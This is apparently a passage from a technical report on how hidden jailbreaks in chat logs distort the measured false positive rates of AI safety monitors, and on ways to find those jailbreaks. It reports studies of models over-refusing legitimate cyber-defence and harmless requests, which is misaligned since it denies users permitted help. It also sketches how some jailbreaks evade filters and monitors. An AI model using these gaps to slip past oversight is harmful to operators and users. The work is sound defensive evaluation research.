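| Recall on hidden attacks | 95% | 30% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 0.57% | 0.35% |

Monitor A raises half as many false alarms as monitor B and catches three times as many attacks, yet its measured false positive rate is higher. An operator who compared the two on this column alone would buy B. For this pair, contamination above about 0.15% is enough to reverse the order; it need not reach 0.5%.

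A published comparison is more trustworthy if it set every monitor to flag the same share of the same reference and then compared recall. If two monitors both have an apparent false positive rate of 1%, the one that catches more of the hidden attacks flags fewer benign messages. It therefore has the lower true false positive rate as well as the higher recall, and should rank first. The thresholds are still stricter than intended, and the ranking can be wrong if the test attacks differ from the hidden ones. A monitor that is unusually good at spotting the attacks a filter missed will use more of its allowed flags on them, and may then catch fewer attacks than a rival on a benchmark of cruder attacks.

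Hidden attacks barely change some measures, such as the AUROC. Jain and colleagues show that contamination at rate p moves the AUROC towards one half by p times its distance from one half. At a contamination rate of 0.274%, a true AUROC of 0.990 would be measured as 0.989. The same hidden attacks more than triple a false positive rate of 0.1%. Readers can therefore largely trust an AUROC measured on lightly contaminated logs, but they have good reason to doubt the false positive rate in the same paper.

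*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves that this kind of contamination doesn't change how monitors rank by AUROC or by balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate. A monitor that catches more hidden attacks has a slightly higher measured false positive rate, but it also misses fewer test attacks, which lowers its balanced error by more. The proof requires the hidden attacks and the test attacks to come from the same distribution. If monitors A and B each catch the test attacks at the same rate as the hidden ones, their measured balanced errors are 2.8% and 35.2%, so A ranks well ahead of B.

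Menon and colleagues also give evidence that balanced error and AUROC are essentially the only measures with this property. Neither suits an operator who can handle only a few false alarms. A monitor that flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 5% of attacks has the same balanced error as one that flags 0.1% and misses 9.9%, but the first raises fifty times as many false alarms.

### How cleaning can push the rate too low

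One way to remove hidden attacks is to run another filter over the reference and delete whatever it flags. If that filter resembles the monitor, it will also delete many of the chats that the monitor flags by mistake.

Suppose a reference contains 10,000 messages, all of them truly benign, and a monitor flags 100. Its true false positive rate is 1.0%. The evaluator then runs a guard model and removes the 160 messages it rejects, including 60 of the 100 that the monitor flagged. The monitor flags 40 of the remaining 9,840 messages, so the measured rate is 0.41%. Removing 1.6% of the data has cut the measured rate by more than half.

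The overlap causes the problem. A filter that rejected 160 messages at random would delete only one or two of the 100 flagged ones and leave the rate at 1.0%. But guard models often learn from similar data and react to similar cues, such as a question about exploits or a violent scene in a novel, so they are likely to raise false alarms on the same messages.

Over-cleaning does more damage when the evaluator also sets a threshold on the cleaned data. The highest-scoring benign messages are gone, so the threshold is too low and the monitor exceeds its target false positive rate in use. Bashari and colleagues tested an extreme version with images. They deleted the images that the detector itself scored highest, removing exactly as many as there were outliers in the reference data. With a target of 1%, the true false positive rates were 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6% for contamination of 1%, 3% and 5%.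 Deleting the right number did not keep the rate at 1%, because the detector could not pick out the right images.

They then used the true labels of the 50 highest-scoring images to delete only the real outliers. The true rates were 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.8%. The comparison suggests that deleting high-scoring items is safe when someone first checks that they are attacks.

Cleaning can also leave hidden attacks behind, and the two errors then shift the measured rate in opposite directions. Add 27 hidden attacks to the example with 10,000 benign messages, and suppose the guard model misses them all while the monitor flags 24. The measured rate after cleaning is 0.65%, below the true 1.0%, even though more than a third of the flags are correct detections. Nobody could tell from the 0.65% alone which error was larger.

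### Why the logs alone cannot reveal the contamination rate

Even with plenty of data, it may be impossible to estimate p from the scores without someone reading the messages. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) show in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that very different contamination rates can produce exactly the same observed data.

The same argument applies to chat logs. Suppose 0.274% of the messages in a log follow a certain attack pattern. Now suppose a broader definition of "attack", under which half of all attacks follow that pattern and the other half look exactly like ordinary traffic. A log with 0.55% attacks under this definition contains the same mixture of text as before. No statistical test on the text can distinguish the two descriptions, but they imply different true false positive rates for the same monitor.

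Choosing among the possible answers requires an extra assumption. Blanchard and colleagues assume that neither class contains a portion that looks just like the other class. Under that assumption, the data determine a single answer, which is the highest contamination they allow. The assumption is doubtful for chat logs. A teacher may paste a well-known jailbreak into a chatbot to ask how it works, and a novelist may describe a crime in the words of someone planning it. If ordinary traffic contains messages like these, the method would count some of them as hidden attacks and overestimate p.

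Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' densities is a linear function of chosen features. Their method then estimates the error rates from noisy labels alone, and in their simulations it performed almost as well as a method given clean labels. They also assume that, within each class, label errors don't depend on the content of the message. A toxicity filter's errors depend heavily on content, so an evaluator probably couldn't rely on the method for a filtered log without checking some messages by hand.

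Underestimating p is safer than overestimating it. Yao and colleagues ran simulations in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, and allowed a 10% chance of exceeding the false positive limit. With 2,000 examples per class, the classifier exceeded the limit in 46% of runs when they assumed 7% of the labels were wrong, and in 0.5% of runs when they assumed 3%. Under the 3% assumption, it still missed fewer positives than a classifier that ignored the label errors (23% against 27%). Even unbiased estimates of the error levels failed to keep the risk at 10%, because such estimates are too high about half the time.

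### When the same logs serve as training data

Developers also use chat logs to train monitors, as examples of messages that should not raise an alarm. The monitor then learns from the hidden attacks to treat some attacks as harmless.

In the mildest case, hidden attacks only rescale the classifier's scores. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, considered a classifier that learns from labelled positives and treats everything else as negative. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones multiplied by the share of positives that are labelled. For example, if 80% of the attacks in the training data are labelled correctly and the rest are among the negatives, a message that is certainly an attack would score 0.8, and a cut-off of 0.5 should move to 0.4.

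The order of the scores stays the same, so an operator who sets the threshold from a clean benign reference is not harmed. An operator who keeps the default cut-off of 0.5 would lose some recall. Menon and colleagues reach the same conclusion for mutually contaminated data in general, where training on the wrong labels preserves the ideal ranking but changes the right cut-off. These results apply to a classifier that has learned the probabilities well. With limited data, label errors also make learning harder. Bashari and colleagues observed that their outlier detector separated the classes less well as its training data became more contaminated.

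Hidden attacks in a filtered log are not a random sample of all attacks, so training on the filter's labels can make a monitor rank messages in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of the politely worded requests for malware in the training data are attacks, but the filter labels only a tenth of those as attacks, so 9% of the requests carry an attack label. Suppose also that 30% of the crude role-play prompts are attacks and the filter labels nine tenths of those, so 27% of the prompts carry an attack label. The malware requests are three times as likely to be attacks, but a monitor that learned these labels perfectly would rate the role-play prompts as three times as suspicious, and no threshold can correct that ranking.

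Errors that depend on the message do not always have this effect. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of such errors leaves the correct order unchanged. The malware example falls outside that range because the filter's errors are concentrated on messages that are very likely to be attacks.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of correctly labelled prompts. Each week after that, the detector labelled the new prompts and the team retrained it on those labels, so any jailbreak it missed entered the training data as benign. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained every week on correct labels. A detector that was never updated caught 95.8%.

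That experiment probably shows the method at its best. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so correctly labelled copies of a template would usually outnumber any that the detector had missed. Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails against completely new kinds of attack. If every example of one kind of attack is labelled benign, the monitor has no correctly labelled examples to offset the errors.

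Such a monitor can also look better than it is if the evaluator measures its false positive rate on messages from the same log. Suppose that training on the log lowers the monitor's recall on the hidden attacks from 90% to 20% and leaves its true false positive rate at 0.1%. If 0.274% of the test messages are hidden attacks, the measured false positive rate falls from 0.35% to 0.15%. Keeping the training and test messages separate would not prevent this, because the same filter labelled both sets and missed the same kinds of attack in each.

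## Separate hidden attacks from other causes of a high alarm rate

A monitor may flag many messages in a chat log because the log contains hidden attacks. It may also do so because the log's harmless text differs from the data on which the operator set the threshold, or because the monitor reacts to words such as "exploit" or "payload" regardless of the request. Hidden attacks need new labels, unfamiliar harmless text needs a new threshold, and a monitor that reacts to single words needs better training data.

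Reading the flagged messages is the most direct way to find the cause, but some quicker tests can show whether hidden attacks are a plausible explanation.

| Test | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the contamination rate that would explain the flags | Whether hidden attacks could be the main cause | Requires a guess at recall on the hidden attacks |
| Remove messages with known jailbreak phrases and measure again | Whether well-known templates cause the flags | Misses attacks without such phrases |
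| Train a classifier to tell the log from the calibration data | Whether the harmless text differs | The difference may not affect the monitor |
| Add sensitive words to harmless messages | Whether words alone trigger flags | Edited messages may be unlike real ones |
| Test on messages that cannot contain an attack | The false positive rate without contamination | The messages may be unlike real traffic |

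### Thresholds set on Dolly and applied to chat logs

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how often jailbreak detectors flag real conversations when their thresholds are set on written instructions. They ran five detectors on four open chat models, for 20 pairs in total. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, such as activations. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable each stretch of text is under a language model. The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts, then counted flags on 500 prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

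The MTK detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% budget. On WildChat, the flag rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs. The exception was the HiddenDetect detector on the Mistral model, which flagged 1.6%.

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the excess could be due to chance. The team calculated that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, but most pairs exceeded that on ToxicChat. When they calibrated MTK on samples of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, it still flagged less of ToxicChat than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of text mattered more than the number of examples.

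Tehabsim and colleagues tested for contamination by removing the WildChat prompts that contained explicit jailbreak markers. The flag rates changed little, so familiar jailbreak templates were not the main cause of the high alarm rate. But a search for markers cannot find a polite request for malware or a jailbreak written in the user's own words, and WildChat's automatic labels could have missed those too.

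The size of the gap is stronger evidence against contamination. Solving the formula for the apparent false positive rate for p gives the contamination rate that would explain a result:

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

If the Dolly thresholds flagged 5% of benign WildChat messages and the detectors caught every hidden attack, 15.8% of the WildChat prompts would have to be attacks to explain the 20.0% that MTK flagged on Llama-2. GradSafe, another of the detectors, flagged 28.6% on Mistral, which would require 24.8% to be attacks. Piet and colleagues found attacks in 0.274% of their WildChat sample. The panel of models that screened a large pool of unflagged chat messages rejected only 4.1%, including messages that were just offensive.

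The lower a detector's recall, the more hidden attacks it would take to explain its alarm rate. Windowed perplexity flagged about 16% of WildChat on every model but caught only 23% to 36% of the team's test attacks at the same thresholds. If it caught hidden attacks at a similar rate, they would have to make up more than a third of WildChat to account for the flags. Windowed perplexity responds to improbable wording, so unusual but harmless text is a much more likely explanation.

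For ToxicChat, human labels limit the possible contamination. Lin and colleagues counted 7.10% of the messages as toxic. Even if all of these had been left in the benign set by mistake, MTK's alarm rate would have risen from 5% to at most about 12%. The measured rate was above 23% on three of the four models.

MTK and one other detector had also learned from a separate set of Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts therefore scored especially low, which made the threshold too low for other text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and windowed perplexity had no such examples, and their alarm rates still exceeded 5% on both logs for every model.

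New thresholds from ToxicChat brought MTK's alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall across twelve kinds of attack fell sharply, for example from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2. Most of this loss probably comes from keeping false alarms near 5% on this traffic, since hidden attacks in the log can account for so little of the gap. Contamination is therefore a weak reason to keep the Dolly threshold.

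Thresholds set on ToxicChat also worked better on WildChat, and vice versa, than Dolly thresholds did on either. We would expect this if real users' messages share many features that Dolly lacks. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because both logs could contain similar attacks.

### Measuring how far two sets of text differ

An evaluator can also check whether the text in a log differs from the text in the calibration set, without running the monitor. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes training a classifier to tell one collection of attacks from another and using its AUROC to measure the distance between them. The same method works for a log and a calibration set.

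Hidden attacks alone could give such a classifier only a small advantage. Suppose the two sets contain the same kind of harmless text, and the log also contains hidden attacks at rate p. At best, the classifier ranks every hidden attack above every calibration message. It can do no better than chance on the other log messages, ranking them above calibration messages half the time. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed p + (1 − p)/2, or 0.5 + p/2.

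With 5% contamination, the limit is 0.525. If the classifier reaches 0.9 on messages it did not train on, the harmless text must differ as well. That difference may still have no effect on the monitor's scores. For instance, the classifier might recognise Dolly by its punctuation.

### Why WildChat thresholds flag more of LMSYS-Chat-1M

The gap between two chat logs is smaller, which makes contamination harder to rule out. In Karne's two filtered pools, thresholds set to flag 1% of WildChat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS messages, while thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS messages flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat messages.

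Both pools probably contain hidden attacks, so only the difference in their contamination rates matters. If the monitors caught every hidden attack, the LMSYS pool's contamination rate would have to be 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than the WildChat pool's to account for the difference in alarm rates. If they caught half, it would have to be 2.0 to 5.3 points higher.

A difference of one point is possible, but five points would be surprising. ToxicChat comes from the same source, and jailbreaks would still make up about 1.6% of it after OpenAI's filter.

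The pools also differ in language. English messages make up 46% of the WildChat pool and 79% of the LMSYS pool. Suppose a monitor flags English messages at one rate and all others at another, and both rates are the same in the two pools. The language mix has the largest effect if the monitor flags only English messages. To flag 1% of the WildChat pool, it must then flag 2.17% of the English messages. At that rate, it would flag 1.7% of the LMSYS pool. The lowest observed figure is 2.0%, so under these assumptions language can explain only part of the gap.

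Redaction could also raise the alarm rate. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, placeholder tokens replace personal details, and 28% of the prompts in Karne's LMSYS pool contain these tokens. If monitors flagged 1% of the other prompts, they would have to flag between 4.6% and 10.3% of the redacted ones to produce the overall rates. They might flag redacted prompts more often because the tokens look strange, or because messages that name a person more often contain insults or role-play.

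An evaluator can't separate these explanations using only Karne's overall rates, but could with the underlying data. Comparing flag rates within each language would remove the effect of the language mix. Replacing the placeholders with invented names and scoring the prompts again would show how much the placeholders contribute to the gap. If most of the gap remained after both checks, the next step would be to search for hidden attacks.

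### Overreaction to sensitive words

A monitor can also flag a legitimate message because it contains words associated with attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The requests count as legitimate because the participants were trying to protect systems. Three language models refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% for prompts without such words that the paper describes as equivalent in meaning.

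These refusals came from chat models, but a monitor could make the same mistake. A reader who saw the requests in an anonymous log, without knowing about the competition, might well label some of them as attacks.

Researchers can test the effect of particular words more directly by adding them to harmless prompts. The NotInject test set contains benign prompts with one, two or three words that often appear in prompt injections. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) uses the 113 prompts with three such words to measure how often defended models refuse harmless input.

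*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several guard models on all three groups. The guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The rate rose from zero to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard and from zero to 2.65% for Llama Guard 4. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged none of the prompts.

The groups are small, so 10.62% is twelve prompts and 2.65% is three. A monitor with an actual false positive rate of 2.6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 113 prompts. A perfect result on this test is therefore weak evidence that the monitor meets a false positive budget of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

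Sensitive words also explain only some false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-4o judged the toxicity of benign online comments. It was more likely to flag comments with offensive terms, but about half of its false positives contained none, so a list of forbidden words would not have found them.

A high score doesn't prove that a message is an attack either. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on 872 harmless but difficult texts from outside sources. The false positives contained security vocabulary but no instruction to override anything, and the detectors rated them as nearly certain injections. An evaluator who removed the highest-scoring log messages as presumed attacks would delete false positives like these.

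Harmless prompts full of trigger words, such as those in NotInject, are useful for diagnosis, but they should not be used to set the threshold for ordinary traffic because the detector may then miss most attacks. *Confidently Wrong* reports an example with the detector ProtectAI v2. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless text in a prompt collection called deepset, the detector missed 13.6% of jailbreaks in another set. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of NotInject instead, it missed 94.7%.

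### What one reader found in 200 WildChat prompts

An informal check from 2024 found causes unrelated to attacks or sensitive words. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (mikes, July 2024) examined a defence that trains a model to erase harmful internal representations. One concern was that the defended model refused more harmless prompts. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user tbenthompson gave five models 200 English WildChat prompts, all classified as non-toxic.

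Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 18.5%. Llama 3 refused 5.5%, the defended version of Llama 3 refused 9%, and GPT-4o refused 2.5%. tbenthompson then read every prompt that at least one model had refused. The Claude models often declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification. In other cases GPT-4o, which graded the answers, had mistakenly marked an answer as a refusal.

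At the contamination rate that Piet and colleagues found, a sample of 200 would contain about 0.5 hidden attacks on average, but Claude 3 Opus refused 40 prompts. The sample is small and the models are old, but the result suggests that a high count may come from the grader or from a policy on another subject, such as copyright.

The same user also tried adding sensitive phrases to harmless requests. The defended model refused to help someone with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". On a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, it refused 38.5% of them, while the original Llama 3 refused 4%. On WildChat, the difference was only 3.5 percentage points. A random sample of ordinary traffic contains few messages that expose this weakness, so the refusal rate there can be low even if the model has it.

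### Messages that are benign by construction

An evaluator can build attack-free test cases instead of searching a log for attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) does this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the attacked runs, an AI agent reads a document or message that contains an injected instruction, and the paper tests whether probes on six open models can detect it.

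For each attack, they scored the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection, which they call the clean twin. They also replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice in the same formatting, or with an instruction meant for a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. All flags on these cases are false positives.

The table gives median flag rates at the default threshold. The training data for the "matched" probes included clean runs and harmless notices, but not the instructions to people.

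| Harmless case | Standard probes | Matched probes |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the injection's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% |

If the probe flags the clean twin, it must be reacting to something in the conversation other than the injected text. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven simple statistics, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest text, reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the standard test. The injections tended to arrive at predictable points, and the standard probes had learned this pattern.

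At a stricter threshold, where the standard probes flagged only 1% of normal tool outputs (the text that tools return to an agent), they still flagged a median 22% of the harmless notices, compared with 2% for the matched probes. Tests on ordinary traffic would miss much of this problem, because both kinds of probe would appear to meet a 1% limit on false alarms. In an application where users often receive such notices, the standard probes would produce far more false alarms.

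To check why a chat message was flagged, an evaluator can delete the suspicious passage and score the rest. If the score stays high, the passage is not the main reason for the flag. If the score falls, the passage contributed to the flag, but it could still be harmless text that resembles an attack.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected benign tool outputs by another method. Agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack and recorded what the tools returned. This gave 339 benign outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

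Fifteen prompt-injection detectors flagged from none to over 90% of these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench, but only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. PIGuard gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. So a very high alarm rate is possible without contamination.

Liu also changed the format of harmless text while keeping its content. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of software documentation pages, but 5.6% after Liu removed the markup. A third detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of its input. It flagged 85.6% of the τ-bench outputs with the generic label "other" and 4.4% with the correct label. An evaluator should check that the monitor receives its input in the right form before searching the data for attacks.

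The labels in these tests are certain, but the data is simulated. Liu warns that real web pages and long documents are messier, and that rates in real use will differ because format alone has such a large effect. Chat logs contain real messages, but their labels are doubtful.

### How closely WildChat resembles production traffic

Even a perfectly labelled log would give the wrong false positive rate if its conversations were unlike those the monitor will face. OpenAI can check this for WildChat against its private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then used a model to grade the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and compared the rates with those in production.

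The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of eleven. Sheahan and Carroll call this surprisingly accurate, given that the behaviours ranged from common to extremely rare and WildChat was two to three years old. For six behaviours involving agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages.

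*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the accompanying paper, compares WildChat with recent production data as a source of test conversations. Estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from the production data. The paper concludes that WildChat is informative but "substantially weaker".

Both studies measured how models behave, not how often monitors flag harmless messages. A false positive rate also depends on the mix of conversations, so errors of a similar size are plausible. With a threefold error in either direction, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat could have a rate from 0.03% to 0.3% in use.

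The production figures from Cunningham and colleagues fit this range. Their two systems had refusal rates 1.4 and 2.6 times as high on WildChat as in production.

WildChat contains little output from agents' tools, so it is a poor substitute for the traffic of a monitor that reads such output. Operators can instead sample their own recent traffic, which should be a closer match. But real traffic also contains attacks, so they would still need to search the sample for them before treating it as benign.

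## Search a benign set for hidden attacks

At the contamination rate that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat, someone reading messages at random would find about one hidden attack in every 365. The search methods below reduce the number of messages a person has to read, but each finds only some kinds of attack, and the attacks it misses stay in the benign reference. They are listed roughly from least to most effort.

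### Matching known jailbreak texts

The search that needs the least compute compares each message with the text of published jailbreaks, without using a language model. It works well on exact copies, which are common. The seven templates that Zhao and colleagues counted appear almost 10,000 times in WildChat. But the search misses copies with a few words changed and jailbreaks that nobody has published. Someone also has to read the matches, because some users paste a jailbreak and then ask for something harmless.

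Searching for typical phrases catches some of the edited copies. Piet and colleagues noticed that "if you have understood" often appears near the end of universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request. They searched for a few such phrases in JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from online forums, and found 223 universal jailbreaks. Reading the remaining prompts turned up another 715, so the search had found only about a quarter of the total.

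A looser search compares meanings instead of words. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned chat messages and 666 published jailbreaks into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. An expert who tried the tool found a group of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in which users obtained explicit stories by telling the model to begin with a content warning. The closest published jailbreaks shared only scattered words with these prompts, and the expert judged the trick to be a separate kind. It had appeared in an earlier paper, but not in the one that supplied the 666 jailbreaks. So even this search's results depend on which list of jailbreaks the evaluator uses.

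### Running several classifiers

Adding a second toxicity filter finds more toxic messages but few more jailbreaks. On ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter caught 10.5% of jailbreaks and Perspective caught 1.2%. Even if they caught entirely different jailbreaks, the two together would find only 11.7%. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, caught 60.5% of jailbreaks, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Toxic messages make up 7.10% of the whole dataset, so a random sample would contain about the same share.

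Language models are more promising, because an evaluator can ask them about jailbreaks directly. In September 2026 the maintainers of *sharetrawl* ran two models over 243,997 publicly shared conversations. They first scored every conversation with GLM-5.3-flash, a cheap model, and sent those scoring 5 or higher to Claude Opus 4.8, which gave each a score from 0 to 100 and listed the kinds of harm it contained. The maintainers flagged the 14,998 conversations (6.15% of the total) that Opus scored at 50 or higher.

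Claude tagged 1,173 conversations as jailbreaks, 0.48% of the total. It tagged misinformation far more often, in 84% of flagged conversations, so the overall flag is a poor indicator of attacks.

The cheap model rejected 151,783 conversations, which avoided 62% of the expensive readings. To estimate how many flags it missed, the maintainers had Claude score 2,000 of the rejected conversations. Claude flagged one, which gives a miss rate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.28%. Across all the rejected conversations, that is about 76 missed flags, or 429 at the top of the interval.

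This is a good result for harmful conversations in general, since the cheap model missed at most 3% of what Claude would have flagged. The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks because they are a small part of the total. If all 429 missed conversations were jailbreaks, the cheap model would have missed 27% of the jailbreaks Claude would have tagged.

The check also doesn't measure Claude's own mistakes, because no person read the 2,000 conversations. If Claude fails to recognise some kind of attack, the check will have missed it too. The 0.48% is not an estimate for WildChat because, as the maintainers warn, the labels are model judgements and people tend to share unusual conversations.

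The maintainers also ran other classifiers on single turns.

| Classifier | Rule for flagging a turn | Turns flagged | Turns scored so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity of at least 0.5 | 1.69% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Probability of "unsafe" of at least 0.9 | 4.80% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | The filter's own verdict | 2.79% | 57.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | The models' own verdict | 2.98% | 98.7% |

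Much of the variation comes from the settings. Zhao and colleagues ran Detoxify on WildChat with a cut-off of 0.1, and it flagged 8.12% of user messages. The gap between that and the 1.69% here doesn't show that WildChat is more toxic, because *sharetrawl* used a cut-off of 0.5 and its turns include replies.

The 2.79% could also change a lot by the time OpenAI's filter reaches the end of the file. The filter is working through the file in order, so the turns it has scored come mostly from the platforms near the start. Rates differ widely between platforms, and the two-model search flagged 2.28% of Perplexity conversations but 10.37% of Grok conversations.

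### Estimating what two classifiers both miss

Capture-recapture is a method from ecology for counting animals that nobody can see all at once. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimate is:

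N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The earlier estimate that about 13.2% of WildChat's user messages are toxic comes from this formula, with Detoxify and OpenAI's filter as the two catches (8.12% × 6.05% / 3.73%).

The formula assumes that an attack one filter catches is no easier than average for the other to catch. Suppose a log contains 1,000 attacks, 500 crude and 500 polite. Each of two filters catches 80% of the crude ones and 4% of the polite ones, and within each kind their errors are independent. Each filter catches 420 attacks, and both catch about 321 of the same ones. Together they find 519. The formula estimates a total of about 550, so the evaluator would conclude that about 30 attacks remain, when there are actually 481.

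False flags cause the opposite error. A harmless message that only one classifier flags raises n₁ or n₂ but not m, so the estimate comes out too high. Zhao and colleagues judged most of the WildChat messages with a single flag to be toxic, which could mean any share above half. If 95% of them were toxic, along with every message that both classifiers flagged, the estimate would fall from 13.2% to 12.6%. If only 60% were, it would fall to 8.7%, below the 10.46% that at least one classifier flagged.

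An evaluator can remove the false flags by reading a sample of each group, but cannot tell from the counts whether the filters' errors are dependent. Even a perfect estimate would only give the number of toxic messages. The method doesn't work for jailbreaks because toxicity filters catch too few of them. ToxicChat contains about 178 jailbreaks. If OpenAI's filter and Perspective erred independently, the number of jailbreaks caught by both would average 0.2, and the formula would usually require dividing by zero.

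### An older method: voting among models trained on time slices

Network security researchers had this problem long before chatbots. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else, so it learns to treat an attack in its training data as normal. In 2008, *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues) proposed a way to clean the data without anyone reading it. The method assumes that any particular attack appears only briefly.

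They recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers. For each server, they split the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. All 100 models voted on every packet in the next 100 hours, and the team removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal. A model trained on a slice containing an attack would classify that attack as normal, but most of the others would flag it. The team trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours.

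Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram detected none of the attack packets on any server. After cleaning, it detected all of them, with false positive rates between 0.10% and 0.34%. Cretu and colleagues then broke their own assumption by putting one attack into every slice, and detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%.

Popular jailbreaks probably resemble the attack that appeared in every slice. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and never updated it. It still caught 94.5% of the jailbreaks in December, so most of them must have looked much like the early ones.

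Some of this persistence comes from the way they built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic, added at ten a day based on votes at JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. Half the time, the simulation chose a prompt in proportion to its total votes, which favours prompts that have long been popular. But real users copied prompts too. In WildChat, 531 users sent the Do Anything Now prompt 2,337 times, and it is unlikely that they all did so within a few short periods.

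Voting would therefore tend to leave the most copied templates in the benign reference, although it might remove jailbreaks written for a single use. Text matching is better at finding copied templates than single-use jailbreaks, so an evaluator could combine the two methods.

The greater danger is that voting also removes rare but harmless text. Cretu and colleagues wanted to remove rare packets because they are of little use in a model of normal traffic. Chat logs vary far more than network traffic, and deleting their unusual harmless messages would make the measured false positive rate too low, as other kinds of over-cleaning do.

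Cretu and colleagues suggested that sites could deal with persistent attacks by sharing their models of abnormal traffic, reasoning that an attacker could hardly target every site at once. That is less true of jailbreaks, because anyone can paste a published prompt into every chatbot on the same day.

### Screening by the model's reply: the JailbreaksOverTime audit

Piet and colleagues took the benign prompts for their JailbreaksOverTime benchmark from WildChat, a service that had not filtered what people sent, so they expected to find some jailbreaks. They sent each prompt to Mistral, an open model, and ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the replies. The filter flagged the replies to about 1,200 prompts, or about 6%. The team read all of these prompts and found 54 jailbreaks. They relabelled those and kept the other 19,650 prompts as benign, so the known contamination was 54 in 19,704, or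 0.274%.

This search looks for harmful replies. A model with safety training should rarely produce them, so a harmful reply suggests that something in the prompt got around the training. The search doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so it can find new kinds of jailbreak. The team read about 22 prompts for each jailbreak they found, compared with 365 if they had read at random.

The 0.274% is a lower bound because the search can only find a jailbreak if Mistral gives a harmful reply and the filter flags it. Piet and colleagues describe several ways the search can miss one. Mistral may refuse, or the user may have attached a harmless or mild request to the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks nearly reached the limit on how much text Mistral can process at once, so it wrote little or nothing in reply. The filter also makes mistakes and has no category for working malware.

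The team's other results suggest how much the search misses. Their automatic system, active monitoring, starts with the same screening step. When a reply is harmful, the system takes the user's request out of the prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks whether the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. It caught only 81.5% of the benchmark's jailbreaks overall but 95.9% of those that drew a harmful reply, which implies that about 85% drew one.

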